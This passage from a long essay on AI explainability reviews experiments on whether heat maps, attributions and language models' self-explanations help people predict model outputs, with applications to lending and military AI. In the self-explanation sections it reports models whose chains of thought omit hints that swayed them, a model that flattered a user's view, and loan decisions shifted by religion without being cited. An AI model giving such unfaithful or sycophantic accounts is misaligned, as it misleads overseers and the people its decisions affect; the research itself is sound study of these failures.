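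Secrecy offers less protection than companies sometimes suggest. The Commission's impact assessment describes how attackers can build a copy of a model, study it, and use what they learn to design inputs that deceive the real system. They don't need an official explanation to do this, but they do need many queries. An ordinary borrower who applies once a year can't learn about the model that way. Secrecy may therefore stop honest applicants from planning while only delaying determined fraudsters.

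A company could instead give the sensitive details to a supervisor and a shorter account to the public, much as the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets allows. The supervisor could then check for rules like the one about batteries and form expectations about untested cases. The applicant still could not plan around anything the company left out of the public account.

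## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

To test whether explanations help, researchers have shown people a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict what the model will do with new inputs. Explanations helped a lot in a few of these experiments, and little or not at all in most of the others.

### How the experiments work

Participants first study some inputs with the model's output for each. Some participants also see an explanation of each output, such as a heat map. Everyone then guesses the model's outputs for new inputs. The share of correct guesses measures simulatability, and the difference between the groups measures the effect of the explanations. If people who saw only examples are right 62% of the time and people who also saw heat maps are right 70% of the time, the heat maps raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

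*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two tests of whether people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input, such as the next loan applicant, which is mostly what a regulator needs to do. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version, such as the same applicant with a higher income. This is mostly what a refused applicant needs to do.

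Such a test is easy to design badly. LIME's explanations, for example, can include the probability the model gave to its answer, so anyone who sees one for a test question can read off the output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained only the practice examples in their forward test.

Participants can also score well without knowing anything about the model. If a classifier is right about 90% of photographs, someone who ignores it and correctly names the animal in each one will predict 90% of its outputs. To correct for this, researchers often choose test items so that the model is wrong on about half of them. This tests the explanations more fairly, but makes the model look less predictable than it would be in daily use, where it is usually right. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, instead counts separately how often people pick the right bird and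 how often they pick the bird the model chose.

Hase and Bansal tested the same students on the same items before and after they saw explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that practice alone may improve people's performance the second time. They used separate groups instead, and gave one group heat maps computed without the classifier to check whether any colourful overlay would help by making people look more closely.

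Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make their predictions without using the explanations, and when they do, a high score is weak evidence that the explanations were useful.

### Practice taught people more than heat maps did

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. They recruited 280 online workers, who gave 28,000 responses. Each worker was given a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 practice images and 50 test images. Some workers guessed whether the model would be right, and others guessed its exact answer.

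| | Will the model be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 58.3% (always guess "right") | 31.4% (always give the model's commonest answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers who saw the model's results during practice | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples with feedback were enough for people to learn patterns in the model's answers. In the exact-answer task, many images had nothing to do with the question, but the model tended to answer anyway. If asked about the colour of an object that wasn't in the picture, it might name the picture's main colour. Workers also learned that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and gave answers like "daytime" when asked the time.

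The researchers then added three kinds of explanation: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them), maps of the image regions and words it gave most attention to, and Grad-CAM heat maps. None made a statistically significant difference, whether people saw them with feedback, without it, or only during practice. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

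The heat maps did contain some useful information. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and a numerical description of the image. People looking at the same kind of map apparently could not extract that information.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from heat maps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half the participants also saw heat maps of those examples. Those with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the rest. The difference was barely statistically significant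 (p = 0.045).

Participants in all groups were much better at predicting the network's successes than its mistakes. They were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. The researchers had deliberately included many failures, so the network was right in only 42.9% of cases, but participants expected it to be right in 67.3%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm conclusions about each type of mistake, but the general pattern is worrying if explanations are meant to warn people of errors.

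The heat maps changed what people thought about. Features that a map can mark, such as body parts, made up 83.9% of the features named by participants who saw the maps and 54.6% of the features named by those who didn't. People without maps more often mentioned the background, colours or image quality. If poor lighting made the network miss a cat, a map that marked the ears could have drawn attention away from the lighting.

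### When heat maps helped

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of the heat map experiments, with 1,150 participants. They compared six methods on three tasks, with about 30 people in each group. Participants studied five examples, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this twice with new examples.

In one task, the classifier used the background to tell wolves from huskies, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had built. In another, it distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people cannot do. The third task used a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds for two of the six methods and the comparison groups.

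| | No heat maps | Heat maps unrelated to the classifier | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points for the wolves and huskies, the largest gain in any of these experiments. For the leaves, plain gradients clearly improved accuracy, while Grad-CAM's smaller improvement was not statistically significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The best method therefore varied by task, and identifying it required testing people.

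Colin and colleagues think the main reason is that heat maps show people where to look but not what to look for, as with the wolf classifier and the X-rays. When a heat map marks a fox's ear, people can't tell whether the network responded to the ear's shape, width or colour, and both kinds of fox have ears. The researchers used software to measure how similar the marked regions of the two categories looked, and found that heat maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but three tasks are too few to provide strong evidence for it.

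They also found that methods that were more faithful, as measured by the deletion test described earlier, did not help people more. The relation was weak at most, and the more faithful methods seemed to help less. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of faithfulness from that of other differences between the methods, such as how cluttered the maps look.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used invented data and a simulated AI. Its 200 participants saw line charts of a quantity changing over time. The charts did not represent anything familiar, so participants could not fall back on general knowledge. The AI sorted each chart into class A or B based on one stretch of the line. A heat map marked that stretch, overlapping it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% depending on the participant's group. Participants had 20 practice charts with feedback and then 20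 test charts, still with heat maps but without feedback.

People whose maps were 70% or 55% correct predicted the AI less accurately than people with fully correct maps. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The less accurate maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants did much better than chance, so a faithful explanation may still not help many people predict the AI.

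Some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it was using. They might have found a clue that happened to appear alongside the right pattern, in which case their predictions could fail on charts where one appeared without the other.

### Explanations of text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 university students, who made 2,166 predictions between them. One neural network judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and another used facts about a person to judge whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Apart from LIME, the explanations were:

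- a rule that nearly guarantees the output as long as certain words or facts stay the same, from a method called Anchor
- a series of changes that would tip the output into the other category
- the most similar case that the model had learned to compare new inputs with, which they call a prototype
- a combination of all four

Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% of those for personal data. LIME raised accuracy on personal data by 11.3 points, though the plausible range is about 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests, with a similarly wide range. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect. At the usual threshold for significance, about one in 20 comparisons will appear to succeed by chance, so the evidence for either method is fairly weak. With so few students, the experiment could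 also have missed modest benefits.

Students' opinions of the explanations did not indicate which ones worked. They gave the combination some of the highest ratings for showing why the system "thought what it did", but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct, which users cannot check in practice. A company that surveys customers about its explanations may therefore be measuring how much customers like them rather than how well they work.

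One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows how an accurate explanation can be useless for prediction. The network judged a review that called a film "bittersweet" to be positive, and Anchor gave that word as a sufficient condition for the output. The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the output became negative. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave people no basis for predicting the output once that word was gone. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after students had seen explanations.

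*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals of the kind the CJEU suggested for credit scores. The 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI. Some saw a counterfactual with exact values, some a counterfactual with a range for each feature, some the importance of each feature, and some no explanation. The researchers then removed the AI's predictions and the explanations, and asked participants what the AI would predict for other houses. No group did significantly better than the others.

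Counterfactuals with ranges did not teach participants to anticipate what the AI would do in the next case, but they did help with the current one. While participants could still see the AI's prediction, those who received ranges estimated the true price better than those without explanations. Later they also chose more often to let the AI decide, at least when they could see all the details of the house. Röber and colleagues treat the better estimates as a sign of understanding, but the estimates may partly reflect a greater willingness to follow the AI, which was generally more accurate than the participants.

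### A formula that people can see

An interpretable model ought to be easier to predict, since people can do the calculation themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, using a formula that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The formula used either two or eight facts, and only some participants could see its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and estimates, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the formula.

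In the first two experiments, people who could see the two-fact formula predicted its output most accurately. Those who could see the eight-fact formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Having to do eight multiplications instead of two seems to have overwhelmed people who might otherwise have made a sensible guess from earlier examples. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that 1,000 people working through simple models predicted the output less accurately when a model required more operations. Publishing a long points table therefore does not guarantee that applicants can use it.

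Seeing the formula did not help people catch its mistakes either. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from how odd the apartment was. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected the mistakes better in the third experiment, in which everyone wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

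An overseer who can predict exactly what the software will output may still fail to notice that the output is absurd, which matters for the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. Warning overseers about unusual cases, or having them form their own opinion before they see the output, may help more than showing them the model's weights.

### What the successful cases had in common

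Explanations helped most clearly when people could name the feature identified and look for it in the next input. They could do this with snow, the veins of a leaf or the number of bathrooms, but not with the shape of a fox's ear inside a red blur. LIME did better on personal data than on film reviews, perhaps because a table has the same columns for everyone, whereas a word that mattered in one review may not occur in the next.

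An explanation also seems to help more if it corrects a wrong assumption. Most people would expect a wolf classifier to look at the wolf, so they learn much more from a heat map that marks the snow than from one that marks the animal. The model also has to follow a rule simple enough to remember, which is true of a classifier with one crude shortcut but not of most networks that work well. Heat maps may therefore make badly flawed models more predictable while doing little for good ones. These conclusions are plausible but not established, because they come from comparing experiments that used different people, models and tasks.

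Most participants were also new to the model and spent less than an hour with it. An engineer who works with the same network for months might learn more from its heat maps, but these experiments do not show whether they would.

Wider reviews also report mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Rong and colleagues' 2024 survey of user studies, which found often inconsistent results for trust, understanding and how well people perform with AI. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations influence people's judgements, though not always for the better. In one study it describes, implausible explanations made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. In another, explanations helped people judge whether stock price predictions were correct.

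The experiments from 2026 refine the earlier findings without overturning them. The most encouraging recent result comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which found that people predicted language models' behaviour better when the models explained themselves in words. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers built the test questions.

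### What attributions cannot reveal

Some of these failures may come from short training or from pictures that are hard to read. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that many attributions have a limitation that even a perfect reader could not overcome.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model's score is a sum of parts, the attributions for the score are the sum of the attributions for the parts. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, in which the score can rise and fall freely as an input changes. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

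A model with a single input is enough to show the idea. Suppose two lenders score applicants only by income, and the baseline consists of four equally common incomes:

| | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Score from model B | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 55 |

An applicant who earns £30,000 gets 50 points from both models, 5 below the average. Income is the only input, so completeness requires its attribution to be −5 in both models. But if her income rose to £40,000, model A would give her 10 more points and model B would give her 10 fewer.

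Suppose she knows the attribution but not which model the lender uses, and wants to know whether the higher income would raise her score. The attribution is the same for both models, so however she reads it, she has the same probability *p* of answering "yes" in either case. "Yes" is right for A and wrong for B, so her chance of being right is *p* with model A and 1 − *p* with model B. The average of the two is one half, the same as tossing a coin. Linearity extends the argument to more inputs, because when a model adds separate points for each fact, we can treat each fact as a small model of its own.

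Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several uses of attributions: learning how a model responds to changes in an input, finding out whether it relies on a shortcut, and working out how to get a different decision. The earlier example showed a mild form of the same problem, since the applicant's value of −25 for income understated how much a better-paid job would help her.

The theorem shows that attributions *can* be this uninformative, but not that they usually are. Few lenders would knowingly use model B. If the applicant knew that the lender used a points table with a fixed number of points per £1,000, she could work out from the attribution that each extra £1,000 is worth 1 point, because she loses 5 points for earning £5,000 less than the average of £35,000. But she would need to know the type of model as well as the attribution. For very small changes, the gradient gives the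 right answer whatever the model. The theorem also doesn't show how well Grad-CAM or LIME performs, because their numbers don't generally add up in the way it requires.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and rent paid, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. No single ranking of those features can then be faithful to both models, and a list that doesn't rank one above the other is incomplete. An applicant who spends a year working on the top reason for her refusal could find that retraining has moved it down the list, even though the new model is just as accurate as the old one.

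Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than complicated attribution methods. This requires access to the model and a specific question, such as whether earning £40,000 would help this applicant. A regulator who asks whether *any* applicant would lose points by earning more still has too many combinations of inputs to test.

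## Do language models' explanations of themselves predict their behaviour?

Heat maps and Shapley values come from a separate calculation run on a model. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can also write its own explanation. Suppose a bank gives one the text of a loan application and asks whether to approve it. The model answers "refuse". When the bank asks why, the model writes a paragraph about the applicant's income and missed payment that could have come from a loan officer.

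When a language model is asked why it refused a loan, its explanation is a second output. The model repeatedly computes a likely next word from the text so far, which here is the application, its answer "refuse" and the question "why?". Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation behind the refusal. The training text contains many examples of the reasons people give for refusing loans, so the model can write a convincing explanation whether or not those reasons affected this decision.

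Researchers call a language model's explanations of its own answers self-explanations. A post-hoc self-explanation follows the answer and cannot have influenced it. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning first and computes the answer partly from that text. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it may leave out other factors that influenced it.

### Testing an explanation on altered questions

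Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, took the counterfactual test used on classifiers and applied it to language models' explanations of themselves. The test measures what they called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to altered questions. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said was not hard to find.

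Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Their inferences matched GPT-4's answers 81% of the time when it had reasoned before answering and 84% when it had explained its answer afterwards. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (a correlation of about 0.02). Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and Chen and colleagues warn that this may not make explanations more predictive.

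Later studies, like the experiments on classifiers, compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the difference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, which is the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanations removed.

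### What the 2026 studies found

Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable results. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, mostly on yes-or-no judgements about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The altered question described another case from the same data that differed in at most two ways. The researchers used five language models as observers and 7,000 pairs of questions.

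Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. The gain was largest for diabetes (42.8% on average) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

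People benefited much less from explanations than language models did in the January study by Hong and Roth. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

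The participants' notes suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the next question. A plausible detail that did not affect the next answer could lead people to abandon a correct guess.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to a loan applicant reading a letter.

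*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. Another language model then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, across 1,204 pairs. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

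| Explanation | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| An attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The plain template worked far better than the fluent rewriting. Chains of thought from the model Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, but also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage that would help to predict the answers of any model reading it.

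*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) found no benefit from ordinary self-explanations. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in real chatbot conversations, then edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. After the researchers renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

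An observer had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the frequency of the behaviour changed by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed by 15 or less. The researchers asked two other models, one small and one large, to explain their own odd behaviour. These explanations did not help any of the five observers make their predictions. The observers ranged from a small language model to Claude Opus 4.8.

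The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations backed by experiments. The new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate than they had been with the conversation alone. The explanations were specific and sounded confident, but the causes they gave were often wrong.

### Why the findings differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain why their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. A model that judges patients from a short list of facts can name the ones that mattered, and an observer can check whether the next patient shares them. A long conversation has no such list, and the model's response may depend on a parameter name or the order of two sentences, which an explanation about the general subject is unlikely to mention.

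How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. An observer that already predicts well has less to gain, and a weak one may benefit simply from having the question spelled out. Most of the positive results come from tests with language models as observers, and none of these studies tested people on decisions like loans.

Results also depend on how researchers alter the questions. In the January study, explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points on questions with added context, but lowered it by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. Mayne and colleagues used naturally occurring cases. Karvonen and colleagues used edits that an investigating model had selected as promising and tested, so even those that made no difference looked plausible.

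Two studies tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, and the replacements provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The model's own explanations were consistently better, but another model that sees only the question and the answer can write one that is nearly as useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model and a different model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, and the second learned to predict that behaviour as well as the first did.

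Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this instead of relying on a single run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models. For one, Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so random variation explains about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

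### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular case. Researchers often test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

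*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the earlier work. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that hints of this kind influenced models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed account can still be incomplete.

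Young repeated the test on 12 models with published parameters. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out more in general. Either way, a customer who receives only the final answer could miss an influence that the bank can see in the reasoning.

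*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any readable account has to leave something out and the steps it includes may still have affected the answer. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a partial record, but a partial record is less useful to a refused applicant if it omits the deciding factor.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 attempts.

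The evidence closest to lending and hiring comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They tested seven models on loan, job and university applications. Their software made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, and counted how often the decision changed in each direction. The software reported a detail only if the model rarely cited it as a reason.

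In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical but a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the refusal, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, but in its reasoning for the approval, good credit outweighed the same ratio. Religion did not appear as a factor in either.

The software ran each version only once, so a single pair could differ by chance. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In the hiring test, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black people, typically by 3 to 5 points.

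These effects are small, and the loan applications were synthetic. Models' explanations also do not always obscure the influence of such characteristics. When Mayne and colleagues asked models to predict people's incomes, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make the explanations more likely to mislead than usual. The explanations misled more often when education or occupation changed.

### Training and prompting for better explanations

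In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. This worked very well for planted hints. On one set of questions, the share of hint-influenced answers that the other model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's last donut and added that she thought it was fine. Before the training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning gave no sign that her opinion had influenced the answer. After the training, the model still agreed with her, but its reasoning now showed her influence. The model first wrote that the act was inconsiderate, then that it would adjust its answer to fit her view.

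The method helped much less outside that setting. It improved predictions on more general altered questions by only about 2 points, and training on hints did not carry over to those questions. It also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. A developer could therefore report excellent results on one test of faithfulness while the model's explanations remained poor elsewhere.

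Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, training models to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But the user has to think of the right edit first, and anyone with access to the model could try the edit instead of asking.

Prompting can make explanations look better while making them less accurate. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to change a text just enough to reverse their own judgement of it, then checked whether the models judged the edited text differently. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When told to identify their main reasons first, the models made smaller edits that more closely matched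 the passages people considered important, but these edits reversed the judgement less often.

Any such result may apply only to the models and tasks tested. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied greatly with both. All the models these studies examined are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

### Could a lender pass on the model's own account?

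A lender that forwards a language model's explanation without checking it risks breaking the law. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure actually applied to the person's data, and American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal. The model's explanation may meet either requirement, but the fact that the model wrote it is little evidence that it does. An employer that fully automates its rejections of job applicants runs the same risk under the GDPR.

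The two applications that differed in religion show how a refusal letter could leave out a factor that may have affected the decision. If the lender had forwarded the model's reasoning, the refused applicant would have read that her debts were too high for her income. That may have been a real factor, and she could have checked the figures. American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, but she would not have learned that a different sentence about religion might have got her the loan.

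The lender, unlike the applicant, can run the model again. Suppose the draft letter gives a missed payment as the reason for refusal. The lender submits the original application 50 times, and the model refuses it 45 times. It still refuses 44 times out of 50 when the lender removes the missed payment, but only 6 times when the lender changes the income to £45,000. The letter should therefore give income as the reason. If the model had refused the original application only 27 times out of 50, the outcome would have been largely a matter of chance, and no list of reasons would fully explain it.

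To find reasons that the explanation leaves out, the lender would also have to vary details it doesn't mention, such as religion, address or how formally the applicant writes. Arcuschin and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of applications to detect effects of a few percentage points. A lender might therefore discover that religion affects some of its decisions without being able to tell which customers were affected. It would need to correct or replace the model, because it could not write those customers an accurate letter.

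A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to write the letter. If the decision comes from a points table, so do the reasons, and an employee can check each sentence of the letter against the points.

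## Can a system be predictable without being explainable?

Predictability and explainability can occur in any combination:

| | People can explain the result | People cannot explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A short points table | A medicine that works in trials for unknown reasons |
| Not predictable | A readable program whose result people learn only by running it | A large neural network in unfamiliar conditions |

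Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, although researchers are still unsure how it works. Trials show how often it helps and what side effects it has, so a doctor can plan treatment around it. The trials provide error-rate predictability, but a doctor cannot tell from them whether the next patient will respond.

A system can also be easy to explain but hard to predict. One example is a program with a single rule. It starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The output is the number of steps, which is 10 for 26, 111 for 27 and 18 for 28. Anyone can explain the 111 afterwards by writing out the steps, but few people could guess it from the rule.

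The program's owner can learn the answer early by running it. A bank can do the same with a neural network that is no longer being trained, by entering tomorrow's application tonight and reading the score. This works only for someone who has both the model and the exact input. The applicant doesn't have the model, and nobody has the inputs a self-driving car will receive next week.

A network's place in the table also depends on where people use it. It resembles lithium when conditions are familiar and its error rate is known. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper, warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. Engineers who trained and tested a tank detector only on summer photographs may be unable to explain its outputs or to say how often it will be wrong in snow.

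### Weapons

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) is an early study of predictability and understandability in military AI, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It treats the two as separate requirements. A system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. The study also distinguishes technical predictability, which is how consistently a system performs, from operational predictability, which is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that maps a network of tunnels may be extremely reliable, but its operators cannot know exactly what it will do there because they do not know what is in the tunnels.

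Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, answers that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. Wood cares about whether people can predict what the drone will do *given* what it encounters. That is a reasonable standard for the drone, but a commander who orders an attack also needs to know what the weapon is likely to encounter. Suppose a missile reliably strikes any vehicle with a certain heat signature. A commander who knows this rule, but not whether ambulances with that signature are on the road, cannot predict how many civilians the attack will endanger.

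The law of war requires this kind of foresight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Attackers must also weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage. These rules concern a weapon's effects, and none expressly requires anyone to explain how it works.

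In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the retired British air force lawyer William Boothby questions whether good test results are enough, because a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He expects states to demand more trustworthiness where mistakes would do more harm. Human decision-makers also make mistakes, but Boothby thinks their mistakes are usually easier to understand and learn from.

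Wood doubts that explanations would help soldiers much. Some autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI and have been in use for decades. A soldier who knows when such a missile works and when it fails can use it responsibly without explaining its choices. If an AI weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. If a soldier can intervene, an explanation short enough to read in combat will probably omit some of the factors that affected the weapon's choice.

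Explanations can also create false confidence. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin: two heat maps of the same dog photograph looked very similar, although one showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Wood would rather have soldiers train closely with a particular system until they can anticipate its behaviour, much as soldiers do with animals. He sees explanations mainly as a tool for engineers. But soldiers can learn only from the situations they train in. An explanation that helps an engineer find a shortcut in the system before the weapon reaches soldiers also helps those soldiers, even if they never see it.

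### The draft rules from Geneva

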